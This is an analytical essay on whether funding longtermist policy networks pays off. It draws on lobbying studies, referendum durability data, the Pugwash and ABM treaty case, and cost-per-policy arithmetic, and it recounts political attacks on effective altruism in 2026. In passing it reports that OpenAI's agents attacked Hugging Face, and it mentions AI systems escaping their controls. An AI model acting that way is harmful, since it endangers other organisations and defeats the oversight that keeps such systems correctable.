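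Asking for government oversight can also hurt the company that asks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan. The company seems unlikely to have planned this for its own benefit.

A rule may benefit a company and still make people safer. Many large DNA manufacturers have voluntarily paid to screen orders for dangerous sequences since 2009, while some competitors haven't. A legal duty to screen would help the careful companies by removing their rivals' cost advantage, and it would also close a gap that a terrorist could use. Legislators can judge such a rule by asking whether it reduces the danger, whether a cheaper rule would reduce it as much, and whether a small newcomer could comply. They need advice on those questions from people the companies don't pay, and Public First is poorly suited to provide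 it because half its money comes from Anthropic.

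## Whether network-building changes policy enough to justify its cost

A donor who pays for a think tank or a fellowship programme is betting that contacts made now will help to change policy later. The bet could pay off even if most attempts fail, since one good law might protect millions of people. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Governments can do things about catastrophic risk that nobody else can, so a single change of policy may do a lot of good.
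2. Ties to officials make it more likely that they will listen to a proposal and adopt it.
3. The same ties are useful again in the next crisis, or on another issue.
4. Policies stay in force for a long time after a government adopts them.
5. Few other people do this work, so the policy probably wouldn't have happened without the network.

Most of these quantities multiply one another, so a low value for one can cancel out high values for the others. A network that gets laws passed easily is still a poor investment if the next government repeals them, or if other advocates would have gotten them passed anyway.

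### What lobbying achieves in Washington

Studies of lobbying often start from famous policy fights, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they are. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this by sampling organisations from official disclosure reports, giving the busiest a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue she had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees social workers could charge in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

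Policy hadn't changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large, with 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%, and many small refineries expected to go bankrupt. Such large changes support the premise that governments can do a great deal at once, but they also mean that somebody with a lot to lose will usually fight back.

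Money predicted success very weakly. The researchers compared each group's lobbying budget, campaign donations, membership and other resources with whether it got what it wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won 47%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

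There are several reasons for this. A rich group that pushes for change alarms other rich groups, which then spend money to stop it. Rich and poor groups often campaign together, so they win or lose together. Past lobbying has also influenced the law, so a wealthy industry may be defending what it won decades ago.

Even a strong coalition without opponents can fail. In 1999 nearly 100 groups, including phone companies and consumer organisations, set out to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The House of Representatives passed a repeal bill with two votes against. The Senate had other priorities, so supporters tried to attach the measure to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the proposal died in committee.

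A review for the Cato Institute points out that money still buys interest groups a chance to influence policy, even if it doesn't ensure that they win. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a small, entrenched top tier of these groups still influences which policies pass, although the total spending on each side cancels out. This suggests that maintaining a presence in Washington for years is worth more to a longtermist donor than one expensive campaign.

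Resources also mattered more when one side had far more than the other, which was the case on only 19 issues. Challengers with a large advantage got a change on five of 12 issues, while defenders of existing policy with a large advantage kept that policy on six of seven. A network that wants new rules is therefore attempting the harder task, and may get better value from defending a good rule already in force.

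### Allies inside government

About 40% of the advocates in the sample were government officials, many of whom lobbied their own colleagues. Sides with more mid-level allies, such as committee chairs and senior people in departments, did somewhat better, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.18 on three of the four measures of success. This is the most encouraging result for a network that places people in government, but even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Some officials may also have joined a side because it already looked likely to win.

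The president's administration made a much bigger difference. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers' chance of winning a change fell from 24% to 6% when the administration opposed them.

One powerful ally made a clear difference in a dispute over AIDS drugs for Africa. Campaigners wanted to let manufacturers make cheap copies without paying the drug companies that held the patents. Those companies had more resources than the campaigners, and Congress dropped the measure from a trade bill. President Clinton then introduced it by executive order.

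Ties to officials seem to help a little on average and a great deal in a few cases. The evidence for this comes from American federal politics around 2000, mostly from issues before Congress, so it may not apply to the British government or international bodies in Geneva. It suggests that contacts on congressional committees will achieve little on AI while the White House opposes binding rules. A network might then achieve more by working with state governments or preparing proposals for the next administration.

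### Whether ties are reusable

The Progressive Policy Institute, commenting on the same study, argues that even clever lobbyists can't predict which issue will see policy change next, so success depends on a long-term strategy and enough money to sustain it. On 62 of the 98 issues, advocates were at work before the two years in which the researchers first studied the issue, and they continued afterwards. A group that starts making contacts only after a disaster will probably be too late.

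Contacts made while working on one risk aren't always useful for another, though. An official in charge of disease surveillance can do little about exports of AI chips. Contacts with generalists, such as budget officials and national security staff, should transfer better. Ties also weaken when people change jobs. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator, for example, lost about a quarter of their revenue when that senator left office. Networks have to keep spending money to renew their contacts, so donors should expect a recurring expense.

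### How long policies last

In many American states, voters can decide on laws directly in referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that voters had passed or rejected since 1900 by no more than 2.5 percentage points from the threshold. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so comparing the policies that passed with those that failed is close to an experiment in which chance decides what becomes law.

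A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap shrank mainly in the first few decades, as supporters of defeated measures tried again. For example, American towns that narrowly rejected a land conservation measure later passed about 0.28 more such measures, on average, than towns that narrowly approved one. The remaining gap of about 40 percentage points is a good estimate of the effect of winning the vote, because it excludes policies that would have been adopted anyway.

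Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people lose interest. He found little sign that voters changed their minds about a policy once it was in force, but they stopped thinking about it after the vote. Important policies lasted about as long as trivial ones. Policies that affected more people, or got more news coverage before the election, made less of a lasting difference.

Charity evaluators had often assumed that a successful campaign brought a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff put the average at a hundred years or more. One critic replied that evaluators may pick a short period to allow for other uncertainties, such as the chance that a policy becomes irrelevant. Freitas-Groff accepted that the length of the period and the yearly benefit are linked, but said he could see using 50 to 100 years.

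The figure probably overstates the effect of the network's policies, since few of them go to a referendum. He saw a similar pattern in smaller samples of laws passed by Congress, but defeated bills often passed later in a weaker form. Popular policies also tend to pass eventually, and he estimated that the effect at a hundred years was about a quarter smaller for those with more than 55% support.

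Executive action can be much more fragile than legislation. President Clinton's administration issued rules on physical strain at work after the November 2000 election, and Congress soon revoked them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump cancelled it. A network that wins a policy from one administration can make it more durable by getting Congress to write it into law.

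A law can also stay in force after it has stopped being useful. A rule that covers AI models above a certain training cost might still be in force in 2050, when dangerous models could be cheap enough to fall below the threshold. A duty to monitor sewage for new viruses should stay useful for longer. Harmful laws last as long as helpful ones, so a drafting mistake does more harm than the five-year assumption implied.

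### Whether the work is neglected

AI policy was neglected ten years ago, but by 2026 super PACs on both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. One more AI think tank in Washington probably adds less than the first few did. Planning for food supplies after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption still has very few advocates, so a small grant there could make up a large part of the field's funding.

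But a subject's neglect is a reason to fund work on it only if officials might act. Some subjects lack advocates because no department is responsible for them or because nobody has a workable proposal. A donor should find out why a subject lacks advocates before paying someone to work on it.

### Scientists and the 1972 missile treaty

The best-known precedent for a network of this kind comes from the Cold War. In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists and strategists came to think that these defences were dangerous and that both sides would be safer if both stayed vulnerable. Each side held back from attacking because the other could still strike back. If one side could stop a counter-attack already weakened by a first strike, it might risk striking first, and the other would build more missiles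 to get through the defences.

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites. Adler traces the treaty to American experts who developed the idea of arms control, won over their own government and helped spread the idea to the Soviet Union.

One route was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. At first, the conferences were almost the only place where Soviet and American scientists could discuss nuclear policy. Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* that these scientists influenced Soviet policy, disagreeing with observers who thought their influence negligible. He worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista,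 Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the Soviet participants did not at first accept the argument for staying vulnerable, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them that missile defences should be limited or banned.

Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces* calls Evangelista's argument powerful and notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". The book also covers the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Some of the same contacts were therefore useful on two problems nine years apart, which is fairly good evidence that ties can be reused.

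One of the most valuable documents Evangelista found was a report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the treaty, to justify continued government support for the group, so he had the same reason to claim success as a think tank writing to its main funder.

The rival explanation is that both governments were following their own interests. Missile defences were very expensive and could not reliably stop a large attack, so leaders had good reasons to limit them without any advice from scientists. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, including the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin rejected it, and when Soviet policy later changed, Pugwash was only one possible source of the idea. Some scholars add that many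 American nuclear planners never accepted equal vulnerability and kept seeking an advantage. If so, the scientists' theory may have justified the treaty more than it caused it.

Governments also controlled some of the scientists. In the early 1960s the State Department stopped advisers to the US arms control agency from meeting Soviet scientists bilaterally through Pugwash. Other governments, including China's, directed their delegations to serve state interests. A Soviet scientist who endorsed limits might have been persuaded by an American colleague, or might have known that his government was already moving towards them.

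*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests Evangelista's account claim by claim and finds only weak evidence that the Soviet scientists changed their government's view. It considers it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits even if no one had convinced them that missile defences were destabilising. It also doubts that Pugwash had much effect on the two countries' simultaneous agreement on offensive missiles, which may have mattered more for the arms race.

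She still concluded that unofficial diplomacy can have very large effects. As one reader pointed out, that seems too strong for evidence she had rated as weak. A fairer reading is that the scientists made an already possible treaty somewhat more likely, which could still have been worth far more than the conferences cost. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

She chose Pugwash because it was probably a big success. This makes sense if a few big successes account for most of the value of such work, since a donor then needs to know how big they can get, but the donor also needs to know how often they happen. Dialogues would be an excellent investment if one in ten did as much as Pugwash may have done, but they might well not be if only one in a thousand did.

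The case also gives some idea of when experts are likely to succeed. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took five conditions from Cross's work on epistemic communities and applied them to AI:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- Good data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The decision is at an early or technical stage.
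- The experts are credible, and more united than their rivals.

The missile scientists met most of these conditions. In 2020, Belfield thought AI experts largely did too, but he warned that their opportunity for influence might shrink as AI became less new and more political. Much of this had happened in the United States by 2026. Biosecurity now looks closer to the missile case, because fewer politicians have taken sides on it.

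### Why credit is hard to assign

Historians still disagree about how much Pugwash mattered, even after fifty years and with access to Soviet archives. An evaluator of a policy adopted last year usually has much less evidence. A typical issue in the Washington study had 23 major advocates, any of whom might claim credit for the result. Most accounts of success come from the groups that want the credit, and failures leave few records. Some successes also go unseen, such as when an official quietly deletes a bad clause after a phone call.

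Evaluators have three main methods:

| Method | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process tracing | Reconstructs the sequence of events and looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't | Needs internal documents, and covers one case at a time |
| Interviews with officials | Asks the people who took the decision what influenced them | Officials forget, are polite, or prefer to take the credit |
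| Comparison with similar bills | Checks whether proposals with the network's support pass more often than others | Needs many cases, and advocates may pick likely winners |

Process tracing works best when it could prove a claim wrong. For example, dates alone ruled out the British parliamentary group's launch event as the cause of the government's promise. Matching wording can show that officials used a think tank's paper, but they might have written a similar clause without it.

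Interviews can fill this gap, because an official can say what she would otherwise have done. The interviewer should first ask what influenced the decision, without naming any group, because few officials will tell a friendly think tank's evaluator that its work was useless. Former officials may speak more freely but will remember less.

Comparing proposals that had a network's help with proposals that didn't would answer the donor's question most directly, if there were enough of them. Suppose 40% of proposals pass without help and 45% pass with it. A researcher would need about 1,500 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues in total. A network could therefore have a valuable effect that no feasible statistical study would detect, or continue for years with no effect without anyone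 proving it.

Funders could improve on this cheaply by asking independent forecasters, before the work begins, how likely a proposal is to pass without the network's help. The British parliamentary group's staff raised their own estimate sharply after they succeeded, which suggests that hindsight can change such estimates considerably. If funders collected forecasts for fifty proposals, the record would also include the ones that failed.

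### What one extra policy might cost

All the figures in this example are invented. A network costs $50 million over five years. In that time four policy windows open, and in each one the network raises the chance that the government adopts a good policy by five percentage points. The expected gain is:

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 extra policies

The network therefore costs $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million, per extra policy. If its work also provokes opponents who block an average of 0.1 good policies that would otherwise have passed, the net gain falls to 0.1 policies and the cost doubles to $500 million per extra policy.

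| Change to the example | Net extra policies | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.20 | $250 million |
| The network costs $40 million | 0.20 | $200 million |
| Only two windows open | 0.10 | $500 million |
| Ties also help in two later windows, at no extra cost | 0.30 | $167 million |
| The chance rises by 1 point in each window | 0.04 | $1.25 billion |
| The chance rises by 10 points in each window | 0.40 | $125 million |
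| Backlash costs 0.1 policies | 0.10 | $500 million |
| Backlash costs 0.2 policies | 0 | No price is low enough |

Halving the number of windows, halving the rise in the chance of adoption, or doubling the budget would each double the cost per additional policy. The least certain inputs therefore matter most. Accountants can state the budget almost exactly, but the rise in each window could plausibly be one percentage point or ten. Backlash matters even more because the policies it prevents are subtracted from an expected gain of only 0.2. If backlash prevents 0.15 policies, the cost per additional policy is $1 billion, and if it prevents 0.2, the network achieves nothing.

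A rise of five percentage points looks possible but a little generous. In the Washington study, challengers at the 80th percentile for resources relative to their opponents had a 32% chance of getting a change within two years, compared with 17% for those at the 20th percentile. Five points is a third of that gap. But the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two sides, and for challengers the advantage had disappeared after four years.

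The example's $250 million is also only the cost of getting one extra policy adopted. If adoption raises the chance that the policy is in force decades later by 40 percentage points, as in the referendum study, then one extra policy in force at that point costs $250 million ÷ 0.4, or $625 million.

Whether these prices are worth paying depends on how much the policy reduces the risk. If a pandemic would kill 100 million people, and the policy lowers its chance by 1 in 100,000 over the policy's lifetime, the policy would save 1,000 lives on average, at $250,000 each. American regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million, so by their standard the network would be well worth its cost. But charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for roughly $5,000. To match them, the policy would have to lower the chance of the pandemic by 1 in 2,000.

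Nobody can measure a change in risk of either size. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a much smaller reduction in risk as worth the cost, so part of the disagreement about networks is about ethics. The calculation is still useful for comparing networks, because the same uncertainty about a policy's value applies to each.

A donor considering another $1 million also shouldn't rely on the average effect of past spending. The first analyst in a field may get a proposal to a minister who has never heard of the problem, but once there are dozens of analysts, a new one may mostly comment on the others' work.

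### Networks, research, technical work and campaigns

Research sometimes changes policy without much help from a network. Before the Environmental Protection Agency restricted sulphur in petrol, a report showed that doing so would cut harmful emissions much more than other measures, such as redesigning engines. Environmentalists and carmakers both supported the rule, and the refineries struggled to dispute the science. The carmakers had an interest in it, since the alternative was to redesign their engines, but the evidence gave them a strong case.

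Research is usually cheaper than a network and less likely to provoke opponents. If nobody has worked out what the government should do, a donor should generally fund research first. In the invented example, a network with no finished proposal would gain nothing from any of its four windows. Once several good proposals are waiting, another report will probably add less than someone who can take them to the right office.

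Technical work can reduce risk without any official decision. A better mask, for example, protects people whichever party is in power. But somebody has to buy the masks, and companies may refuse a safety measure that costs them money. Even free software for screening DNA orders doesn't help if a company doesn't use it. Technical work and policy networks therefore often depend on each other, and a cheap safety measure is also much easier to turn into law.

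Mass campaigns are harder to judge. In the Washington study, policy changed on 19 of the 34 most prominent issues and nine of the 29 least prominent, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance. Even if the difference is real, publicity may not have caused it, because politicians' own activity can attract the press. Three of the four very prominent issues that saw significant change were major presidential initiatives. Groups with more members did no better than others.

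Coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations won seven of their 16 disputes with business, while unions won only two of 11. This is another reason to consider a public campaign, with partners, for a rule that an industry opposes.

Publicity may also make a policy less likely to last, since the referendum study found smaller lasting effects where public interest was greater. Suppose a quiet effort raises the chance of adoption by five percentage points, and adoption makes the policy 40 points more likely to be in force decades later. The effort then adds two points to the chance that the policy is in force at that later date. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by eight points, but interested opponents enough to reduce the lasting effect to 25 points, would also add two.

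## Democratic legitimacy and political backlash

The legitimacy objection to longtermist networks is that a small, wealthy and demographically narrow group gains influence over decisions about public risk without winning an election or arguing its case in an open contest. Showing that a decision was right doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns who shaped the decision. Citizens can have good reason to resent the way a government adopted a policy, even if the policy is sensible.

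The charge of wealth is easy to support, since one couple provides roughly four-fifths of the money that the network's largest funder directs. To support the charge of narrowness, critics can point to a 2024 survey of effective altruists, cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), in which 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. Many effective altruists have no role in policy, and the survey leaves out older officials and scientists who work with the network but never joined the movement. But the network has recruited heavily from effective altruism, so its younger staff probably have a similar profile.

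The networks' narrow membership matters more because risk policy is not purely technical. Deciding how much to spend on a danger that may never arrive also means deciding who goes without. A healthy graduate of 32 may accept a delay in new medicines more readily than a cancer patient of 70, and is also more likely to take part in the networks' discussions.

Some of these policies were contested more openly than others. California's two AI bills went through months of public argument, and the governor vetoed one of them. Few voters heard that the Cabinet Office was reviewing its method of risk assessment. The objection about a lack of open contest applies more strongly to the less publicized changes, although they also impose the smallest burdens.

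### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known academic version of the objection is *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. It argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. That approach combined three views that few people hold together: strong longtermism, the belief that technology should transform human beings, and an ethics that aims to maximize total well-being.

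Cremer and Kemp thought these values had entered the field's definitions. If an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach humanity's full potential, and that potential means advanced technology, then a society's free choice to stop developing technology would count as a catastrophe. They also feared that people who think the whole future is at stake might accept drastic measures, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to give a much wider range of people a say in both.

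Cremer also described the paper's reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that some readers of the draft had welcomed the criticism, but others had tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. She and Kemp published the paper anyway. They didn't name these readers, so outsiders can't check the account. It is plausible, given how many groups depend on one funder, but it doesn't show that any funder asked for silence.

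In March 2024 the Cambridge centre's researchers and collaborators published a statement of principles that accepted part of this criticism. They noted that eminent academics had helped start movements against human "degeneration" and against famines that never came, and that the resulting campaigns had done tremendous harm. They wanted threats to be identified and measured through scientific methods and peer review, but they wanted everyone to have a say in how society responds. The 27 people listed in CSER (2024) include Kemp, the funder Jaan Tallinn, and Toby Ord, whose work Kemp had criticised.

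Such broad agreement suggests that the principles were easy to sign. The signatories didn't propose a procedure for giving everyone a say, or explain what a think tank should do if the public disagrees with it. Their division of labour is also less clear-cut than it looks, because choosing which dangers to measure already involves judging what matters.

### Other lobbies and elected officials

Members of the network can reply that nobody elects lobbyists for farmers or technology companies either. If longtermists withdrew from Washington, officials would hear more from companies, which employ far more lobbyists. This is a good reply to critics who single out the network, but not to those who think private money has too much influence in general.

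A farmers' union speaks for members who can vote out its leaders, while a longtermist group may claim to speak for humanity or for people who don't exist yet, neither of whom can disown it. Some longtermists argue that speaking for future people counts in their favour, since those people have the most to lose from extinction and no vote. But nobody has authorised the network to represent future people, and its rivals could claim to speak for them too. For example, an advocate of faster AI development might say that future people would want cures for diseases as soon as possible.

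Another reply is that officials still make the decisions. A senator can ignore a memo, and voters can remove the senator. This reply is stronger when legislators debate a bill in public and hear from its opponents than when an official depends on the network to explain what the options are.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. If they are right, longtermist policy networks can ask for most of what they want without asking voters to accept longtermism.

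They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. Their argument for the United States goes as follows:

1. Ord put the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%.
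2. Spread evenly over the century, this comes to about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety.
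4. With a world population below nine billion, each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe would be at least 5/9. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
5. American agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million for each life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

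The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if only they are counted. These figures are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

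Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on strong longtermism would require governments to make almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government might have to raise taxes and cut pensions or medical care to build underground colonies that could restart civilisation. Voters would vote out a government that did this, and Shulman and Thornley think there are also moral objections to the policy.

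They also think that a strong longtermist policy would add little safety, because measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread this decade, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point. The expensive measures that fail a cost-benefit test would come after all the cheaper ones, so they would have less risk left to reduce.

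Refuges for rebuilding civilisation are harder to justify this way, since they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists try to persuade the public to pay for them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. They also want longtermists to commit, in private and in public, to asking governments for no more than citizens are willing to pay for.

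### What the calculation leaves unanswered

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley judge plausible but don't derive. With their cautious figures, the package is not worth its cost if the cut is below about 0.06 points. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high and the package would remove the same share of the smaller risk, it would be worth about $65 billion with the cautious figures, which is less than it costs, and about $800 billion with their preferred figures, which is more.

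Many of the estimates come from longtermists and people close to them. Officials who use the calculation would still be relying on the network's judgement, which is part of the legitimacy objection. The case for the pandemic measures depends least on that judgement, because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

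The calculation also deals mainly with public spending, while many of the network's most controversial proposals would regulate AI companies. A law that delayed new AI models by a year might cost the Treasury little and still deprive people of useful products or medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley recognise that very cautious regulation could have this effect, but their $400 billion figure doesn't include such losses. Their result therefore supports better vaccines much more directly than a slowdown in AI.

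A favourable benefit-cost ratio does not make the process fair. Voters could get a beneficial policy because a billionaire paid for the staff who drafted it. Shulman and Thornley's proposed commitment would help with this, but citizens have no way to enforce a promise about what advocates say in private.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Critics on the left often complain that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. If public attention is limited, even sincere warnings from the network could make these problems harder to solve.

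In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In all groups, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

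The experiments are good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. However, they measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They also don't settle whether institutions can deal with more than one kind of risk at a time, because institutions have limited time. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on a hearing about rogue AI can't use that afternoon for a hearing on AI in hiring. The free staff that fellowships provide could shift a committee's priorities even if public opinion stays the same.

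A better test in Congress would be to compare the number of hearings, amendments and staff hours spent on each kind of harm before and after an office took on a specialist in extreme risks. Work on these harms may overlap, since mandatory reports of AI incidents can reveal both biased systems and systems that escaped their controls.

### How ties become a liability

The network's ties help its members find money, staff and allies, but they also help opponents, who can trace them through grant databases, CVs and forum accounts, most of which are public. In a few days, anyone can map the links from a funder to a think tank, from the think tank to a Senate office, and from the office to a bill.

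A map of the network's funding and personal ties can be accurate and still mislead, because opponents often read it as a chain of command. A grant shows that a funder wanted a group to exist or to do a project, but not that the funder told the group what to say about an event two years later. Former colleagues and friends may share opinions, but they may also have fallen out.

Shared ties are especially weak evidence of coordination in a field with one dominant funder. Suppose three-quarters of AI safety groups have received money from Coefficient Giving. If three groups chosen at random comment on the same incident, there is a 42% chance that all three have received its money and an 84% chance that at least two have. Finding that the groups share this funder is therefore little evidence that they planned their comments together.

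Opponents also hold members of these networks responsible for one another's causes. If a biosecurity specialist's salary comes from a funder that also supports animal welfare, an opponent can link her to the question of whether shrimp can suffer, even if she has never thought about it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By September 2026, warnings about AI had become hard for the US government to ignore. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and "Pacing the Frontier" had shown that many AI company employees were worried. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and several rivals agreed.

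The administration responded by attacking the movement behind much of AI safety. On 14 September President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". They argued that an AI slowdown would help China overtake the United States. Forlini adds that the administration feared for the stock market, which AI shares had pushed up.

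Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, came closest to making the legitimacy objection. In a post that ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reprinted in Spanish, he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that both claim privileged knowledge of where humanity is heading and conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good. The comparison leaves out that the network mostly asks elected legislatures to act, but the criticism would apply to anyone who wanted to bypass them.

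On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The same day, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), an investigation into the backers of organisations that warn of harm from AI.

A memo attacking the movement began to circulate inside the White House the following week. A political adviser to Trump who didn't work there had written it, though some newspapers called it a "White House memo". Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", named Amodei among the people who had built the network, and called his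 family's links to it "the Anthropic knot".

Anthropic's disputes with the administration explain part of this. The company had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes, and Trump's allies thought it employed too many Democrats. Sources told Curi and Caputo that they saw Amodei as an easy target. The administration already opposed strict AI rules, so it might well have attacked a safety movement without any of these ties, but the ties gave it specific people to name and a story to tell about them.

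The movement also had critics on the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The New Republic*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. Gyauch-Lewis accused effective altruists of serving the AI industry's owners. Although Trump's alliesaccused them of trying to hold the industry back, both accounts appeal to people who distrust rich donors.

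After Coxon resigned, amateurs and student newspapers began investigating. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, recalls that right-wing users of X asked whether his post was part of a campaign, began tracing money, and kept coming across effective altruism. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the Harvard Salient, also a conservative student paper, describes recent graduates whom the Centre for Effective Altruism pays to organise on campus. A job advertisement is not enough evidence for the word "indoctrinate", but heavy recruitment at a few elite universities does help explain why the movement is so narrow.

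### How the movement replied

Some of the people under attack distanced themselves from the label. Amodei had already said that he wasn't a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. These statements may be sincere, but they aren't very persuasive to someone who has seen a list of the company's early funders and staff. A fuller answer would admit the ties and explain what they do and don't involve.

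The movement's organisers took a more open approach in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a 9 November AFP report in Khaleej Times. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said people sometimes misunderstood the movement's ideas because they were "just strange enough", and that the movement could explain them better. He thought the attention had made people curious, and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October. He also said global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Coefficient's 2025 figures are at least compatible with this, since AI safety got about $400 million of the more than $1 billion it directed.

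Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of the charity Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader is also the best argument against the charge that the movement is centrally directed, but it means that nobody can correct false claims on the movement's behalf.

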